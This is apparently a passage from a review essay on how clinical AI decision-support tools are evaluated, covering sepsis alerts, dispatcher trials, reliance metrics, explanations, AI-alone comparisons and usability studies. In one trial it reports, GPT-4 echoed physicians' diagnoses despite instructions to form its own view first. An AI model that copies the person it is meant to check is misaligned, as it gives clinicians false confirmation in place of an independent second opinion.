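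The rapid response nurses found their own ways to make the calls easier. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time and mentioned something from the record to show they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this work repair, because the new system disturbed existing relationships between staff and nurses did most of the largely unnoticed work of mending them. A hospital that bought only the software would not get this work.

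Relying on nurses to pass on the model's warnings has disadvantages too. Nurses sometimes waited for more information in the record before calling, because they were uncomfortable raising an alarm with so little to support it. This delay could shorten the early warning that the model provided. Doctors also asked why a patient had a high score, and the nurses could not explain because the scores came without reasons.

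As a result of the interviews, nurses no longer had to call about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Doctors still preferred a call to a pop-up, which they said they were more likely to ignore, and some paid closer attention to a patient after a call even when they doubted the prediction. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, which may have made the findings more favourable.

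Designing and launching the system took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the work of students and trainee doctors. Many hospitals would struggle to match this effort.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the hospital system doubled its compliance with the three-hour sepsis treatment standard after the launch. This is a comparison over time, so other changes in care may have contributed. In the team's baseline, 51% of patients had already received the three main items on time, a share that could not double, so the reported figure must use a different calculation.

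Another hospital team reached a similar conclusion about who should receive sepsis alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and will not see an alert that appears only when someone opens a patient's record. Nurses open records more often, so the team sent the alerts to them. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts to doctors. Both teams used nurses to filter the output, but the second team's alert appeared in a system the nurses already had open.

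### Newer field studies and language models

More recent research suggests that these problems are not limited to the first generation of tools. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians using AI decision support. They had planned to include only tools in clinical use but found too few, and only eight of the 21 studies concerned a tool that was.

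Clinicians in several of these studies did not know what to do with a risk percentage. One emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because it "has not proved helpful to what we do next". Clinicians generally responded better to tools that recommended a specific action, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, unless the advice was impractical. The reviewers note that a prediction can be useful even when clinicians reject it, because it often leads them to order another test or consult a colleague. The review excluded tools that analyse images or text, so it provides little evidence about language models.

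The timing and content of advice also mattered in intensive care. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, interviewed and observed six care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using several prototype tools to decide how to treat complex sepsis cases. Physicians valued information that addressed the part of the decision they were working on, suited their current aims for the patient and added to what they already knew. Recommendations for straightforward cases did little of this. The researchers conclude that tools should concentrate on decisions where practice varies and clinicians must use discretion. The physicians worked on test cases, not live patients.

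Nurses quoted in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describe similar failures on hospital wards. UC Davis Health in California tested BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. One nurse said the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital stopped using it after about a year and said its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

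In another case, a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital led a senior nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with very low blood pressure. Adam Hart, the nurse caring for her, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys could not remove the extra fluid. A doctor instead gave the patient a drug to raise her blood pressure. The alert may well have been right about sepsis, but the standard response was dangerous for this patient. This account comes from Hart, and the hospital declined to discuss the case.

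Language models should reduce data entry, one of the older problems, because they can read ordinary notes. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, introduced in 2025, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, and one physician credited it with finding information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient. In 2021 Wang and colleagues suggested using speech recognition to fill in the record during a visit, and many hospitals now have software that does this. According to Scientific American, the time saved in studies ranges from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day.

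Other problems are likely to remain. A tool that gives advice only when asked depends on doctors noticing that they need help, which the heart-pump doctors seldom did. A tool that gives advice unprompted has to do so at the right moment, which was a central issue in the redesign of AI Consult, a language-model adviser used in Kenyan clinics. Models also cannot use information that nobody has recorded. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of how a patient walks or answers questions, which doctors and nurses notice but often do not write down.

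A language model can also recommend a scan that the clinic cannot perform or a drug that the patient cannot afford, unless someone gives it that information and keeps it up to date. The clinics in Pinggu would still need to connect the tool to the pharmacy's stock list, no matter how well it interpreted their notes.

Language models can also create new checking work. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The head of the unit says it saved more than 200 hours of nursing time in five months, while a nurse at the hospital told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. Sofiya does not advise clinicians, but a language model that does raises the same question of whether it saves more time than clinicians spend checking it. Both accounts are weaker evidence on this question than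 direct observation of the kind the Thai and Chinese researchers carried out.

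## How clinicians accept or reject the advice

Even if a tool gives usable advice to the right person in time, that person still has to decide whether to believe it. Getting clinicians to accept more advice isn't a good goal in itself, because some advice is wrong. The four possible outcomes depend on whether the advice is right and whether the clinician follows it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
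|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Clinicians over-rely on a tool when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they don't follow right advice, whether they reject it or never notice it. A doctor who dismisses a false sepsis alert is therefore using the tool well.

An acceptance rate alone does not show whether the advice was good, clinicians deferred to the tool, or both. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses suggested by AI. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top suggestion in 60.9%.

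Researchers learn more if clinicians give their own answer before they see the advice. The informative cases are then those in which either the clinician or the tool is right, but not both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance = the share of clinicians' wrong first answers that they changed to the tool's right one.
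- Relative self-reliance = the share of clinicians' right first answers that they kept when the tool was wrong.

Perfect reliance would score 100% on both. Clinicians who always obeyed the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

These measures depend on hindsight, so a single case of under-reliance is not necessarily a mistake in judgement. If most of a tool's alerts are false, ignoring one can be reasonable even when that alert later proves correct.

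### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the call and tell the caller to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service had a model that analysed calls and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. On past calls it recognised 84.1% of arrests, about 10 percentage points more than the dispatchers did. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) tested whether alerts from the model would help dispatchers recognise more of them.

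The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded the time. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654. They dropped most of the rest because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry showed no arrest. They also excluded repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already started resuscitation.

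| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls randomised | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model worked as expected, catching 85.0% of all arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. But seeing the alert made almost no difference to dispatchers' speed. Those who saw it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert for the others.

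The researchers concluded that dispatchers apparently did not comply with the alerts, but they mostly inferred this. The system logged the times of both heeded and ignored alerts, but the published results do not include a count of ignored ones. The clearest direct evidence is that dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite an alert. The data do not show whether they rejected those alerts or did not notice them. For the other 296 arrests, dispatchers may have acted on the alert or reached the same conclusion independently.

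The trial was also unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, which required 712 calls, but they had only 654. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. That share was higher than the dispatchers' overall 77.5% because the trial included only arrests that the model had caught, which were probably easier to recognise. The same dispatchers took calls in both groups and could have learned from the alerts, which would have made the groups more alike.

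Dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. According to Blomberg and colleagues, if dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. A city might accept the extra ambulances because early chest compressions can save a life, but a dispatcher who has just seen several false alerts may judge differently during a call.

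The researchers suggest more training for dispatchers and fewer false alerts. The trial tested neither, and training alone might have led dispatchers to accept more false alerts as well as more true ones.

Radiologists have also given too little weight to good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of the radiologists, yet their average accuracy did not improve when they could see its output. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists underweighted the AI's findings. Advice the AI was uncertain about made their performance worse.

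### Doctors who gave up a right answer

Chanda and colleagues reported unusually detailed figures on over-reliance. They built CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, a physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer and gave a final answer.

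Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, with counts calculated from the published figures.

| | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 171 | 110 (64.3%) | 61 (under-reliance) |
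| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 48 | 31 (64.6%) | 17 (over-reliance) |

Physicians under-relied and over-relied on CORA at similar rates, about 36% in each row of the table. Under-reliance did more damage in total because CORA was usually right. Over-reliance affected only 2.3% of all decisions, but about a third of those in which wrong advice could change a right answer. A safety report that gave only the 2.3% figure would make the problem look minor.

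The study used examination-style questions, so a wrong answer had no consequences for a patient. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without help, and some physicians might have corrected themselves anyway. But it separates over-reliance from under-reliance more clearly than the Danish trial could, because it recorded each physician's first answer.

In a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received deliberately incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which may have reduced the loss but did not prevent automation bias.

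By contrast, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. The results are compatible because a trial that deliberately supplies wrong advice measures how susceptible clinicians are to it, while a trial of a tool's ordinary output also reflects how often the tool is wrong. A more accurate tool would cause fewer of these harmful changes, but clinicians might still follow its remaining mistakes.

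### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can judge when to trust a tool. For a risk score, an explanation may list the test results that raised it most. For an X-ray, it may be a heatmap marking the areas that influenced the result. A language model can write out its reasons or cite sources. An explanation could increase acceptance, improve accuracy or do neither, so acceptance and accuracy need to be measured separately.

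Clinicians generally like explanations of AI advice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explainable decision support and rated clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Explanations usually increased trust and confidence but often took more mental effort to use. Most studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the survey included only work from leading journals and conferences, which may favour positive results.

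In some studies, clinicians' acceptance of AI advice and their decisions did not change together. Explanations of a tool that predicts dangerous heart rhythms increased clinicians' confidence but did not change their decisions. In another study, 12 radiographers who saw the AI's diagnosis with and without a heatmap preferred it without, partly because the heatmap often led them to disagree with the AI. A study of support tools in neurology found that explanations clinicians considered clearer were associated with worse performance. Asking users whether they understand an explanation therefore cannot replace measuring how they use it.

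The form of the explanation also matters. One of the surveyed studies tested three versions of a tool that estimates how much blood a patient will need during chest surgery. Sixty-three clinicians saw the estimate alone, the estimate with a chart of contributing factors, or the estimate and chart with a clinical explanation in words. They trusted and accepted the version with the clinical explanation most. A radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also found large differences between formats. A standard answer from a language model raised accuracy by 5 percentage points over no advice. A list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, even though the researchers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five for the group that saw the list. Neither gain was statistically clear.

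*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, found the same mixture of benefits and problems. Of its 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 53 dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of these, these features made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. Twenty-two found that the format mattered, and that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. Some studies fell into both groups.

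Explanations are most useful against over-reliance when they help clinicians notice wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a randomised study with written patient cases, in which some clinicians received advice from a systematically biased AI. According to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), the biased advice reduced diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss. The paper also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained significant errors.

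In the dermatology study, the cited sources helped physicians recognise correct advice but sometimes made wrong advice more convincing. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. The table compares how physicians responded to the advice when they found at least one supporting source and when they found none.

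| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when CORA's wrong answer seemed to be supported by its sources. The sample is small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding them to rate the sources separately from the answer.

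The result also raises doubts about the US exemption for software whose advice clinicians can check for themselves. The physicians in this study reviewed the sources, and many still gave up a correct answer because of a misleading source.

Explanations can limit the effect of a poor tool. In one study that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed, radiologists worked with either an accurate or an inaccurate AI, with or without explanations. Those who used the inaccurate AI without explanations learned false lessons about reading the images, and explanations reduced this effect. An explanation is most likely to help if it looks wrong to an expert whenever the advice is wrong. A heatmap centred on a patient's shoulder might warn a radiologist that a pneumonia finding is unreliable, but one centred on the lungs would reassure them even if the diagnosis were wrong.

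Clinicians may need explanations less as they get to know a tool. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The clinicians valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar situations and when they were first deciding whether to trust a tool. Two explanation methods sometimes gave different reasons for the same alert, but this did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. However, all the alerts they saw were correct, so the exercise could not show whether an explanation would help them reject a wrong one.

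### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Evaluators can also judge reliance by comparing the performance of clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. If clinicians relied on the tool perfectly, the team would do at least as well as either one alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians to work on difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use their normal reference sources. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

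The trial did not show why the physicians failed to benefit. The suggested reasons include poor prompts, fixation on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions that contradicted it, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers tested none of them. The AI also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers had developed its prompt through repeated testing, while the physicians had no special training in using the chatbot.

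In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to test whether a more structured way of working would help. They customised GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and 43 gave their own answers before seeing it. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, although the paper's abstract gives 90%, which is closer to the median of 89.5%.

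This suggests that the way physicians and AI work together matters, but the gains are less certain than they look. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports that the 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who later received a second opinion. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit from thinking about the case again. The figure for the AI alone came from only 30 answers, five for each case.

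The order of work affected both physicians and AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second. Seeing the AI's opinion first helps when it is usually right but could increase over-reliance when it is wrong. When the physician answered first, GPT-4 tended to copy the physician, even though its instructions told it to form its own opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a physician more confident without providing an independent check.

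The nephrology trial tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without the model and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Unlike the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, the unaided group had no reference sources, which may have made the AI look more helpful.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO had an even larger advantage over doctors. In this system, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper on the system published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026)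 in the Korean news outlet iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The table summarises these results. The dermatology figure for the AI alone is calculated from the published counts. The scoring methods differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Clinicians without the AI | Clinicians with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
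| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Microsoft AI, difficult cases | 22% or 36% | Not reported | 83% |
| Microsoft AI, emergency cases | 47% | Not reported | 80% |

In the four studies that tested all three conditions, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, though in the first study the gain was too small to be clear. The AI alone scored highest in all four, although its lead over clinicians using AI was not statistically significant in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Other reviews suggest that a team of human and AI rarely outperforms both of its members. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and considered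 the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Working with AI may suit some tasks better than others. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points in a later trial by Goh's group, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians diagnosed correctly in 65% of simulated visits without the AI and 75% with it.

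### If the AI does better without the clinician

If an AI is more accurate alone than when a clinician uses it, the clinician's departures from its advice must introduce more errors than they correct. In the dermatology figures, physicians ended with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right and with a right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong, a net loss of 36 correct decisions.

Some people would conclude that clinicians' acceptance is the wrong thing to study. As a tool improves, the ideal acceptance rate approaches 100%, and a clinician who accepts everything adds little except delay. On this view, researchers should instead test the AI as a decision-maker and let it work alone wherever it is accurate enough.

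Rajpurkar proposes a limited version of this idea. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Some software already performs close to the level this would need. *Beyond autonomy* cites ChestLink, which screens chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.9%.

One argument for keeping clinicians involved is that they still know things the AI does not. If the physicians in the dermatology study had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for CORA alone. Removing the physicians would have avoided the 67 times they did worse than CORA, but also lost the 31 times they did better. On this view, the aim is for clinicians to judge better when to accept advice, which a higher acceptance rate does not guarantee.

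How much a clinician and an AI can gain by working together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues recommend that a hospital measure this before adopting a tool. Clinicians would record their own diagnosis for each test case, the AI would analyse the same information, and the hospital would count the cases that both got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, a clinician who is wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model that is wrong on 7.5% would both be wrong on about 0.7%. If the actual share were 1.5%, the hospital would know that the tool and the clinicians tend to fail on the same cases.

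The dermatology data show some of this overlap, with physicians and CORA both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with the 27 or so expected if their errors had been unrelated. CORA could still correct most of the physicians' errors, but a second reader that failed on different cases would have caught more.

Another reply is that a model that interprets a clear summary well may do worse when it has to work out which symptoms matter. Clinicians had selected and summarised the cases in the study by Goh and colleagues, who warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician. Microsoft's study partly addresses this objection because its system had to ask for information and decide which tests to order. But the simulation used existing case records, so clinicians had already examined the patients and written down the findings. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores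 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patient outcomes.

Park reports an objection from TechCrunch that the physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Comparing the AI with specialists could narrow the gap between the AI and physicians, but the result would be less relevant to hospitals that have no specialist to call.

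*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues, more practically, that because regulators require human oversight of many tools, the relevant question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. By that standard, the trials by Everett and colleagues and the nephrology team were successes, even though the AI alone scored higher. The oversight requirement is a good reason to study physicians and AI together now, but regulators could change it if evidence from real care showed that oversight was making decisions worse.

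The whole process would still need testing if AI worked alone. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which a system made from the best individual AI agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%, while another combination reached 77.4%. Microsoft's results show that a group of AI agents can work very well, so the Stanford finding is not a general limit. But it does show that combining accurate parts, whether people or software, does not guarantee an accurate system.

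The argument for using AI alone is strongest for narrow tasks in which the AI receives the same information as the clinician and its confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. Even there, Rajpurkar's arrangement would leave clinicians with the harder cases, and they would still have to decide when to follow the advice. For broader diagnostic work, simulations now provide enough evidence to justify testing AI with less supervision in real care. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the emergency department and other hospital settings.

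## What usability and time studies found

A tool can improve clinicians' answers and still take so much effort that they don't use it. Usability and time studies measure whether people can finish their tasks with a tool, how hard they have to work and what they think of it. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes used accuracy as their main measure, and nine used time.

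### What each method can detect

Most usability studies combine several methods, because each has its own blind spot.

| Method | What researchers collect | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud session | Users' spoken thoughts as they work | Confusing screens, missing options, implausible advice | How common a problem is |
| Task completion and error counts | Tasks finished, and finished correctly | Steps where people fail | Why they fail |
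| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten ratings after use | Whether users find the tool easy overall | Whether its advice is right |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Six ratings of effort and strain | Whether the work feels less demanding | Whether users simply checked less |
| Time log | Start and end times | How long a step takes | Work that moves to another person or a later hour |
| Interview | Users' own accounts | Reasons and workarounds | Habits users do not notice |
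| Feedback button | Thumbs up or down in routine use | Dissatisfaction during real work | The views of everyone who does not click |

In a think-aloud session, a clinician works through cases while saying what they are thinking, and the researcher interferes as little as possible. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher spoke only if the clinician had been silent for about 10 seconds. Samples are usually small. *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care* describes 45-minute sessions with two nurses, a medical assistant, a physician assistant and a liver specialist. The team chose this mix to hear about data entry and clinic routines as well as treatment decisions.

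Usability sessions can uncover problems beyond the interface. In *Usability testing of a user-centered clinical decision support tool about asymptomatic bacteriuria*, clinicians tried a tool for suspected urinary infections in older adults and commented on its navigation and labels, errors in the algorithm's logic, and the safety of its antibiotic advice. Researchers can also use recordings of the sessions to study how clinicians think. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* analysed its transcripts to trace how clinicians reasoned through a case and, separately, to collect their views of the tool.

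The choice of testers affects the results of a usability session. In *Co-Designing a Clinician-Centered Video Gait Assessment System for Cerebral Palsy*, 19 rehabilitation professionals, 12 of whom belonged to the project's advisory group, tried a prototype. People who helped to shape a tool know how it is supposed to work, so they may not run into problems that a newcomer would.

The SUS consists of ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are positive and even-numbered ones negative, so the scoring reverses the negative ones:

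SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − rating) for even items]

On the System Usability Scale (SUS), a user who gives 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one earns 3 points on each of the ten items. The total of 30 is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 75. Choosing 3 throughout gives 50. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* uses the common cut-offs of 68 for acceptable and 80 for excellent.

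On the NASA-TLX, users rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think the task went. The simplest version averages the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where lower means less strain.

A single score can't cover all of usability because its parts interact. Azadi and García-Peñalvo, in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements*, sorted 12 interface features under ISO's usability criteria of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Alerts and data entry fell under both effectiveness and efficiency. A shorter data entry form, for example, saves time but may leave out a fact the model needs.

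### A copilot for kidney disease and pregnancy

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used most of these methods on one tool, AICare. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth before 37 weeks. It plots the risk over successive visits, lists the test results that most influenced the estimate and adds a summary written by a language model.

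The 16 participants worked in kidney or obstetric departments in China. Most were doctors, but the group included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each reviewed ten past cases in a quiet office, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same data. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary. For each case, they chose one of four risk levels and rated their confidence.

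| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | Participants | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | Yes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | Yes |
| Time per case | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 12 | No |
| Correct risk category | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | No |

Participants found the work easier and were more confident in their answers, but they were no faster. Their accuracy may have improved, although the sample of eight people judging five cases in each condition was too small to show it. The gain in confidence may not be a benefit, because a tool that raises confidence more than accuracy could encourage over-reliance.

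In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than junior ones, which may explain why they took longer with AICare (132 seconds) than without it (114). Junior clinicians took 75 seconds with it and 111 without. Neither difference was statistically clear, and only three junior clinicians had usable recordings. The grouping is also doubtful, because the paper defines junior as five years' experience or less, which fits five participants, but its workload analysis includes seven junior clinicians.

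AICare's average score on the System Usability Scale (SUS) was 63.9, just under the usual cut-off. It was 72 at a regional hospital and about 55 in two departments of a leading national one. However, the published scores for individual items don't match the overall average. The paper labels the five negative items as already reversed, so that higher is always better, but the ten items then average about 57. The overall score comes to 63.9 only if the negative items have not yet been reversed and one missing answer counts as zero. In that case, the score of 36 for "cumbersome" means that participants tended to disagree that AICare was cumbersome, whereas the paper reports it as a complaint.

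The interviews are easier to interpret than the SUS score of 64 because they identified specific problems, which a single score cannot do. Several clinicians called the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many test results at once. An obstetrician wanted the risk at particular weeks of pregnancy instead of general text. A chief physician noticed that the language model had flagged a digestive disease when the recorded value was zero, and said that a doctor could not trust such a conclusion.

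### What a good score leaves open

The System Usability Scale (SUS) does not measure whether advice is correct. *TeleGlaukos* describes a platform for monitoring glaucoma patients remotely, which scored 79.4 on the SUS with 18 patients and four ophthalmologists. The platform includes an AI module, but the study was not designed to measure how often people used the module, how good its responses were or whether it was safe. A buyer who saw only the score might mistake it for evidence about the AI.

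Usability sessions also use too few cases to reliably find rare dangers. Suppose a tool gives harmful advice for one patient in 100. A test that uses ten cases has about a 90% chance of including no such patient, however many clinicians take part. To test safety, researchers have to choose cases where the tool is likely to fail, or follow many real patients and record errors.

Ease of use in the first hour also does not predict use six months later. Bayor and colleagues found that all 40 decision-support designs in their review had some functional or usability testing, but most were stand-alone systems that did not connect to clinical records. A doctor can find such a system easy to use in a test and still stop using it when every patient requires another login and more typing.

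Usability studies also seldom measure whether patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of accuracy and efficiency, none of which assessed patient outcomes.

### Seconds saved on test cases

On test cases, AI usually makes doctors faster. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had physicians choose treatments for 60 liver cancer cases with and without a language model. Three imaging studies timed doctors reading or reporting scans: *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (liver CT), and *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*. The brain tumour figures below come from the more experienced of two neuroradiologists,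 who reported on 30 past cases.

| Task | Time per case without AI | Time per case with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer treatment, attending (more senior) physicians | 59.2 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Liver cancer treatment, residents | 26.3 seconds | 23.5 seconds |
| Breast ultrasound | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Liver CT, reporting every lesion | 38 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Liver CT, reporting only suspicious lesions | 18 seconds | 17 seconds |
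| Brain tumour MRI report | 86 seconds | 56 seconds |

With the model, attending physicians in the liver cancer study made decisions in half the time, but their first choice of treatment was right slightly less often (63.2%, compared with 66.7% without it). Their top two choices included the right treatment more often. Residents saved less than three seconds, but their first choices improved from 63.3% to 73.0%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model removed the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The attending physicians' first choices do not support this, and their faster decisions may mean that they saved effort or that they skipped some thinking.

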